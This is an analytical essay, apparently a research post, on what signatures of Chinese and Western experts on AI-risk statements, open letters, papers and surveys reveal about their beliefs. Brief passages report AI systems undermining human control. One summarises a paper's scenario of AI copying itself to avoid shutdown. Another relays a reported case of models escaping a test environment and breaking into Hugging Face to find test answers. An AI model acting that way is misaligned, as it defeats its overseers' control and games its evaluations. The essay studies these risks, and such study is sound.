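The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The statement is mainly about people who use AI to attack others. The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They expected dangerous biological abilities to follow more slowly.

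They made many more claims about existing systems than before. They said AI could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They also said that it outperformed experts with doctorates at tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Their demands were more specific too, and called for legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing before release, identity checks for users of the models most capable of hacking, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

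The London statement mentions loss of control only once, in half a sentence near the end, as part of a list of further risks. Anyone who cites the statement as evidence that AI may escape human control is relying on that mention.

The English version puts the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. The English also describes some damage as "now likely", while the Chinese describes it as "hard to avoid". Signatories who read only the English therefore approved a slightly different text from those who read only the Chinese.

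From 2023 to 2026, the time frame of the warnings steadily shortened, from the coming decades to the next year. This was partly because AI had become more capable. But the meetings also covered different subjects, and a meeting about hacking was bound to produce nearer-term claims than one about AI that surpasses humans. Because the statements didn't all address the same question, we can't use them to measure how far anyone's estimate of existential risk rose or fell.

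### Which claims can be checked

The boldest claims are mostly the hardest to check, as a selection from the five statements shows.

| Meeting | Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades | Very little, since decades without a disaster would be consistent with "may" |
| Ditchley | Users can easily get round safety filters | Attempts to get round them |
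| Beijing | Risks could increase greatly as AI approaches human intelligence | Repeated measurements of dangerous abilities, though "could" allows for almost any result |
| Venice | Experts agree that AI at or above human level is likely within decades | A survey of experts |
| Shanghai | Some systems can undermine human control and tend to do so | Experiments on named systems |
| London | Weak non-state actors will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year | Records of attacks and tests up to April 2027 |

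Only the London forecast has a deadline, but three of its terms are vague, including "minimal capacity". The official Chinese translation refers to actors with "extremely limited resources", while Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) refers to actors with "minimal technical capacity". A rich criminal gang with no skilled hackers would fit the second description but not the first.

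The definition of "non-state actors" also differs between the English and Chinese versions. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. If a criminal group attacked a power station on secret orders from a government, the Chinese definition would exclude the group, but the English one might not.

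The third loose term is "certain", as applied to state-level capabilities. If one capability is enough, the forecast had arguably come true before anyone signed it, since the signatories wrote in the same statement that far more people could already perform sophisticated attacks that had once required well-resourced actors. On a stricter reading, it would come true only if someone with little money or skill did something that previously only a state could do, such as shutting down a national power grid.

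There was reason to doubt the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, had found that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited". According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, AI agents lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors without help. These findings don't contradict the London forecast, which would also come true if an unskilled person supervised the agents.

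Later warnings are consistent with the direction of the forecast. In June 2026, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI was "poised to supercharge" hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). The US National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise they need. An open letter with more than a hundred signatories warned that hospitals and technology firms "could soon be at risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

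These are still predictions, and none of them describes a weak group that has already carried out an attack on the scale of a state's. They show that intelligence officials and technology companies had similar expectations, perhaps after seeing the same new models. In early December 2026, with more than four months left, the forecast looks right on the loose reading and undecided on the strict one.

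### Who signed

The first table counts signatories by where their main employer was based at the time, using the lists from CHAI and IDAIS. The Safe AI Forum counts as American because it began as a project of FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit. The count ends with the Shanghai statement because Tsinghua IIIS names only the four founders as signatories in London.

| Based in | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
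|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **31** | **32** |

The Venice count of signatories from China may be one too low. Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene that meeting and attended it, and a directory of IDAIS participants marks him as having signed, but the list of signatories leaves him out.

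The second table groups the same people by type of employer. "State-linked" means a government agency, a national academy or a state-backed laboratory, and "organisers" means staff of the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI. Many signatories have more than one job, so some could fit in another row. Tang Jie, for example, is counted under companies as chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu, but he is also a Tsinghua professor.

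| Type | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 13 | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| State-linked body | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Organisers | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Other, such as think tanks | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The four lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Twenty-five of these people were based in China, and they account for 43 of the signatures. The China figures exclude Chinese researchers working abroad, such as Xin Chen, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed three times.

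Eleven of the 25 Chinese signatories signed more than once. Yao signed all of the first four statements and then the London one. Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, BAAI founding chairman Zhang HongJiang and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying each signed three. Four Chinese signatories were new at Ditchley, nine in Beijing, four in Venice and eight in Shanghai. Barnett's argument about predictable agreement applies here, because anyone could have guessed that Yao would sign the third statement after helping to organise the first two. A repeat signature is more informative when the statement makes a new claim, as the Shanghai one did.

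The organisers' staff would almost certainly have signed whatever the meeting agreed, so their names add almost no evidence. The same may be true of some people from the co-hosting institutions. Three of the thirteen Chinese signatories in Beijing ran BAAI, and five of the fifteen in Shanghai worked at the two Shanghai co-hosts. But working for a host didn't guarantee a signature. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting. Two researchers from the laboratory signed the statement, but Zhou is not on the list.

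Nine of the 25 Chinese signatories worked for state-linked bodies, compared with two of the other 33, both from Singapore. Six worked for Chinese companies, including Zhipu and ByteDance, while Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a Western AI company.

At least five of the 25 are not AI scientists: Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, the investor Tian Suning, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence about the technology.

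Signatories did not necessarily attend the meetings in person. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Venice meeting remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI describes his 2025 trip to Shanghai as apparently his first visit to China. Some signatories probably argued over the wording for days, and others may have seen only a draft.

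### What a negotiated text can hide

The philosopher John Beatty examined this kind of agreement in *Masking Disagreement Among Experts* (2006). He studied a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to advise on radiation. The panel had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose, which was technically difficult and had large political consequences. Its members disagreed but worried about their credibility and authority, so they had to choose between presenting a consensus and accurately describing their differences.

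Beatty explains the outcome using the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance. A group jointly accepts a position when its members agree to let it stand as the group's view, even if some of them privately believe something else. A geneticist who thought the recommended dose too high could accept it without lying, on the grounds that a united panel would do more good than a divided one. But the public would then learn only what the members were willing to endorse as a group.

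The signatories of an IDAIS statement also accepted a shared wording, which can cover very different views. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both sign a sentence that AI "may pose an existential risk". People who disagree widely about how much power is too much can likewise all support the ban on "unduly" increasing power.

The Venice statement probably shows a trace of such bargaining. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels published what he described as the group's recommendations "in full". He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. His version says new research funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development", which matches the demand at the two earlier meetings. The official English text says "a significant fraction" instead, and the Chinese text matches the English.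 Gardels probably had an earlier draft. If so, somebody objected to the figure or thought others would, though nothing in the final text indicates this.

Interviews can reveal a little of what individual signatories think. After the Shanghai meeting, Yao told the Chinese business news service Yicai that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected. Jin (2025) reports in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Yao was concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Yao attributed the argument about humans losing control to "several experts". This is compatible with the statement he had just signed, but noticeably more reserved.

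Masking can also make a group look less worried than it is. If a few cautious members insist on "may", the statement understates the views of everyone who would have written "probably will". So we shouldn't assume that the signatories privately believe less than they signed. To find out, we would need each person's own estimate of the risk, preferably made before drafting began.

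## Other documents with Chinese and Western names

Scientists from China and the West have also put their names to open letters, a journal paper, an expert review and two research agendas, and their governments have signed declarations. None of these documents gives each person's own estimate of the risk, but some come closer than others, depending on the claims in the text, whether each person had to agree to it, and what else they stood to gain from being listed. The counts below cover people whose listed employer was in mainland China, whatever their nationality.

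### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. FLI at first accepted names without checking them, and early copies of the list included Xi Jinping, who had not signed, so those copies can't be used to count Chinese signatories. Genuine signatures are also hard to interpret because the letter asked for one particular policy. A scientist might fear AI but refuse to sign because a six-month pause seemed pointless, or might sign without fearing AI, to hold OpenAI back.

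The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared two months later. Its single sentence states that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and published only the names they considered prominent enough. The statement launched with more than 370 signatories, three of them Chinese, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The three were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi. The list now has at least four Chinese signatories, including Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

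Signatories could not add reservations to the sentence, but they also did not have to accept a clause they disliked to endorse one they supported. It gives no probability, so a signatory need only think extinction likely enough to deserve governments' attention, though someone who thought the danger imaginary could not honestly have signed.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable. It has more than 71,000 signatures. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan had both backed a statement on superintelligence, presumably this one, by the time of the Sanders panel. Zhang Peng, chief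 executive of Zhipu, also signed, bringing the total to at least five Chinese names.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) tallies who had signed at eight AI companies. The only company head who had signed was Zhang Peng of the Chinese company Zhipu. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their leaders had. Nobody had signed at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang's signature may reflect real concern, though Zhipu would also lose less from a ban than the American companies ahead of it.

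The statement itself does not mention extinction. The word appears only in an introductory paragraph headed "Context", in a list of concerns that the race to superintelligence has raised, but Asia Business Daily reported the list as the signatories' own warning. Signatories also did not have to support any immediate restriction. The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets the text as ruling out superintelligence under anything like present conditions, without asking for a particular short-term policy.

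### A paper with twenty-five authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, made a more detailed case. Four of its 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. The paper warned that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", and that this could lead to human extinction.

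They also explained how this might happen. Developers train AI by rewarding it, but the reward only roughly measures what they want, and no set of training data covers every situation. A capable system may therefore end up with goals that nobody intended. To pursue them, it could win people's trust, acquire money, and copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody could switch it off. Companies and armies might also hand over control voluntarily, because those that pay people to check an AI's decisions could lose to rivals that don't.

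An author who disagreed could ask for changes or withdraw. The paper included no minority opinion, so small disagreements could still go unrecorded, as they did among Beatty's geneticists. The authors call their work a "consensus paper", but the consensus is among the 25 of them. They acknowledge in the abstract that researchers have not agreed on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

Co-authoring a *Science* paper whose first two authors are Turing Award winners also helps a researcher's career, which gives people a reason to overlook a sentence they find too strong. This incentive is weaker for Yao, who already had a Turing Award. All four Chinese authors also signed IDAIS statements, so the paper adds arguments but no new Chinese names.

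### Reviews and research agendas

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has far more contributors but commits them to almost nothing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with a team of more than thirty people, who had full control over the content. China was among the more than thirty countries and organisations that nominated experts to an advisory panel, which "provided technical feedback only". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were two of the 24 senior advisers who reviewed a draft, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. One of the writers, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI. None of the eighteen companies that reviewed the report was Chinese.

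A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio, or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, so an adviser could disagree with the chapter on loss of control without resigning or writing a dissent. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic about superintelligence, is a senior adviser alongside Yao. The report's main claim about risk is also cautious: some risks already cause documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise".

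Research agendas are slightly more revealing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out which technical problems scientists should work on and leaves out policy. A planning committee of eight, including Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, sent a draft to everyone at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and revised it several times in response to comments, aiming to keep the "points of broad consensus". Fifteen contributors worked for Chinese organisations, eight of them at Tsinghua.

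The agenda includes research on the risk of losing control of AI, but a person can want this risk studied without expecting it to happen. The contributors included the head of MIRI, which wants to ban superintelligence, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most powerful models. Because the list includes all of these people, a Chinese contributor's name on it is very weak evidence of how worried that person is.

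The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger factual claim. It states that AI behaviour that undermines human control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. Five of the fourteen steering committee members came from Chinese organisations, and the contributors included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The organisers argue that agreeing on where research should go benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". This probably helped them recruit rival companies, but if contributors lose little or nothing by adding their names, the names are weak evidence of what they believe.

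### Government declarations

In November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Scientists do not sign government declarations, and a Chinese official who thought the warning exaggerated or too mild would have had no way to record that view.

The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is the same kind of document. By then the hosts had replaced "Safety" in the summit's title with "Impact". Governments can sign such texts for diplomatic reasons alone. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, writes that China is cooperating with Western safety efforts while also trying to build its own alliances. Those alliance-building efforts led in July 2026 to a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29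 founding members include no major Western democracy.

Companies have also signed commitments at these summits. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of advanced models to join the voluntary safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company that signs is promising to act in a certain way, and may be doing so to reassure customers.

### Which signatures reveal the most

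The table ranks the documents by how strongly a person's name on one suggests that they personally believe advanced AI is dangerous, starting with the strongest.

| Kind of document | Names at Chinese organisations | What a name commits someone to | Room to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authored paper (2023–24) | 4 of 25 | A detailed argument that people could lose control of AI | Ask for changes or withdraw |
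| Open letter making a claim (May 2023) | At least 4 | Extinction from AI is a risk worth prioritising | Refuse to sign |
| Open letter demanding a policy (October 2025) | At least 5 | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | Refuse to sign |
| Research agenda (2025) | 15 | Certain problems deserve research | Comment on drafts |
| Expert review (2026) | 2 of 24 senior advisers | Having given advice | Unlimited, since the disclaimer covers everyone |
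| Government declaration (2023) | None | Nothing personal | None for individuals |

The order of the top two is debatable. A signer can't overlook a single sentence about extinction and doesn't gain a publication by signing it, whereas a paper's co-author might skim a colleague's paragraph. The *Science* paper ranks first because its authors have to defend their reasons as well as their conclusion, and critics can show that the reasons are wrong. The order should probably be reversed for junior researchers, who have more to gain from a paper in *Science*.

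Demands for a policy rank lower as evidence because people may support or reject them for reasons other than fear of AI, as with the pause letter. The IDAIS statements contain both claims and demands, so they rank between the two kinds of open letter.

People may be more willing to put their names to documents that commit them to less. Nobody at Alibaba Cloud had signed the superintelligence statement when FLI made its tally, but an Alibaba employee contributed to the 2026 research agenda. Zhou Bowen is not listed on the IDAIS statement from Shanghai but sat on the agenda's steering committee. Two cases are weak evidence, and both people may have taken part just because they were available.

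The ranking concerns only how much each document shows about the beliefs of the people named in it. An expert review may be the best available guide to the evidence and still reveal almost nothing about what its advisers think. The ranking also doesn't account for the same person appearing on several documents. Zhang Ya-Qin's name is on the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement, the *Science* paper, the expert review and both research agendas. Appearing on all six makes his concern harder to doubt, but it still represents only one person's opinion.

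### A comparison from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing AI research done by AI, in case the world ever needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

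Nobody from a Chinese company was on the list that day. A copy saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The few others worked mostly for smaller American firms. The 267 anonymous signatories also gave their employers, none of which was Chinese.

The silence of Chinese engineers is almost no evidence that they disagree with the letter (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because hardly any of them would have signed whatever they believed. They could have known about the letter, since 吕 (2026) reported it for Yicai the next morning in *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*. But it was a petition to the American government, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome their signatures on it. Beijing restricts foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war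 heats up*.

The letter's main advantage over an IDAIS statement is that some signatories see AI systems before the public does. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Professors in Beijing and Berkeley mostly have to wait for a company to publish such information. Joseph's comment is therefore partly new evidence, whereas an IDAIS signature may only add another interpretation of evidence that others have already seen.

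This is not true of everyone on the list, which also includes recruiters and sales staff. Many signatories may also have been reacting to news from a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to a test. People in Shanghai could have read the same news.

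Seventy signatories added public comments, which show how much people can disagree and still sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. No IDAIS statement has such comments, and a signature with one reveals more about what the signatory believes than any document in the table.

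The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines that replace humanity. If Soares is right, many signatories are more worried than the text suggests.

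The letter's signatories spoke only partly against their employers' commercial interest, so this is a weaker reason to trust the letter than people often assume. A slowdown would delay products and revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also suspect leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. The 62 signatures from Meta are better evidence that people signed against their employer's interest, because Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained on the same day that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

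The signatories were also a minority. By one estimate that thezvi quotes, they made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many others may have agreed without signing, or never seen the letter, but the list doesn't show how many. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, which may explain why its share was highest.

The letter does little to rule out Silicon Valley's culture as the source of the alarm, since nearly everyone who signed works there. Yao's signature may be better evidence that the alarm has other causes, but Yao has not watched an unreleased Anthropic model design its own experiments. The evidence still lacks an account from someone who builds the most advanced models at a Chinese company and can speak freely about what they have seen.

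## Whether the signatories speak for their colleagues

A list of signatories shows how many people agreed with a statement, but not how many of their colleagues refused to sign it or would have refused if asked. The 25 Chinese names on the first four IDAIS lists could come from a profession that mostly shares their view or one that mostly finds it absurd. To find out which, we can look at who is missing from the lists and at surveys of people no organiser picked.

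### Who is missing

Zhipu is the Chinese developer that appears most often among the signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, and Tang Jie signed the Venice one. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang as an initial signatory of that separate appeal. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and someone from StepFun, a smaller developer, appears to have signed in Shanghai.

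IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists an employer for nearly everyone who signed at the first three meetings. None of them worked for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Among the Western signatories, only Sam Bowman of Anthropic worked for a comparable company. So the lists include very few of the people who build the most capable models in China or the West.

We can't tell whether the missing companies disagreed. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek when the Venice meeting took place, so the organisers may never have approached it. Employees of other companies may have had political or commercial reasons to stay away. IDAIS lists who signed but not who was invited, and its website mentions no refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many people declined. The closest thing to a visible abstention is Zhou Bowen's. He attended the Shanghai meeting but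 isn't on its list of signatories.

Zhou's case also shows that a missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks. According to Logogram, his Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China, and he argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, signed both the Beijing statement and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But BAAI has produced little safety research, and by mid-2025 Huang was recommending stronger defences rather than slower development. Ranking the two men by their signatures would wrongly place Huang above Zhou in commitment to safety.

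Some eminent researchers reject the concern. Yann LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), while Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, take the risk seriously. The same survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, but not LeCun's, since he has argued about those ideas in public for years.

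In China, Gao Wen's doubts are milder than LeCun's, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a long way off can still think it will be dangerous. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worries instead about neural networks that behave unreliably. According to Logogram, he said of them in a 2022 speech that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". In the same period he considered fraud with faked videos a serious problem but dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Zhang is not on any of the first three IDAIS lists, and his views would fit only parts of the statements.

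### Two large surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, about 15 per cent of those with working addresses.

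O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024 and published the results as *What are AI researchers worried about?* in March 2026. They wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question and sorted the answers by hand.

| Survey | What respondents had to answer | Answers | Result |
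|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | How probable it is that future AI causes human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 1,321 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Grace and colleagues | How probable it is that this happens because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| Grace and colleagues | How probable it is that AI causes this within 100 years | 655 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
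| O’Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3,718 | 3% named existential risk |

The second row should make us cautious about the exact numbers. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median answer twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so the wording is the most likely reason for the difference.

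The UCL figure of 3 per cent also covers only the answers classed as existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent), and existential risk did not make the top ten, as RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* points out. But the team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, as it did advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. The largest category, malicious use, overlaps with the subject of the London statement, though it also includes complaints about armies and greedy corporations.

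### The argument over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain or varied their opinions are, and prevents them from describing the risks in their own way. They also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

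Other researchers had already made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the AI Impacts questions but declined to answer them because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered them but later regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. If many sceptics declined as Dietterich did, the respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole.

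AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that this can't explain its results. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the figure by answering in large numbers. It doesn't settle the complaint about framing, since someone who has never considered a question may write "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely".

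AI Impacts also argues that UCL had the worse response rate, at 4 per cent. UCL gives the rate as 7.6 per cent, but that figure matches the share of people who started the survey (7,595). The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed were about 4 per cent of those invited, so AI Impacts is right on this point. The UCL team accepts that people who chose to answer were probably not typical.

### Why the two questions give different pictures

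Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and is certain to spread misinformation. If we ask what worries them most, all hundred might say misinformation, and we would report that extinction is nobody's main worry. If we ask how probable extinction is, the median answer would be 5 per cent. Newspapers could then print opposite headlines about the same opinions, depending on which question we asked.

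Something like this probably happened with the real surveys. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86 per cent of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues rank the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals comes seventh. So when AI Impacts asked about concern rather than probability, its results were much closer to UCL's.

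Researchers can also be both optimistic and worried. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, but a researcher can believe that and still take a small chance of disaster seriously.

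The better question for checking a joint statement depends on which sentence we are checking. The Ditchley and Beijing warnings say that AI "may" pose an existential risk, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent could sign them honestly. The demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety is about priorities, so the ranking of worries matters more there. Even on priorities the signatories have some support, since 70 per cent of AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give safety research more weight than it did, though the survey defined safety research broadly.

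A 2022 survey of computational linguists came closer to asking people to sign a statement. It asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the 327 respondents agreed and 64 per cent disagreed. If those researchers were typical, even a cautious warning would have divided the field at that time, and the signatories would have been in a large minority.

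The probabilities themselves deserve little trust. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers. Experts' estimates may vary less, but a median of 5 per cent is better evidence that researchers don't rule out extinction than that they have worked out its probability.

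### Opinion in China

None of these results comes from researchers in China alone. About 8 per cent of the UCL respondents who named a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China. The team ran the survey only in English and did not publish those respondents' worries separately.

AI Impacts compared respondents by where they took their first degree. According to Grace and colleagues, those who had studied in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The group that studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner. AI Impacts adds that this group was less likely than others to take part, so a perfectly balanced sample would have shown slightly more concern.

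The difference in timing had already appeared in AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers with Chinese first degrees expected it to take 28 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while those with American first degrees expected it to take 76. But "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many of the researchers counted as Asian had moved abroad. A Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California, for example, would count as Asian. The comparison gives no reason to think Chinese signatories are unusual among Chinese-educated researchers, but it can't show what researchers living in China believe.

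There appears to be no published survey of AI researchers in China from 2025 or 2026. As of October 2025, AI Impacts had not released the results of its 2024 survey. The closest substitute is an older poll of students and scholars in AI-related fields by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which Zeng Yi runs. In that poll, 76 per cent thought "strong AI", a term covering human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable. The question was about AI's capabilities, so someone could answer yes without expecting any danger.

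Corvino and Li (2024), writing in *Survey*, describe that poll and one they ran themselves in April 2024. They questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, recruited through forums open only to current students and paid a few yuan each. They asked how worried the students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". About 17 per cent agreed that AI could pose such a threat and 64 per cent disagreed. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm.

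The students' answers also depended on what they were comparing AI risk with. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. A journalist could therefore cite the survey for or against the claim that China's best students take the danger seriously.

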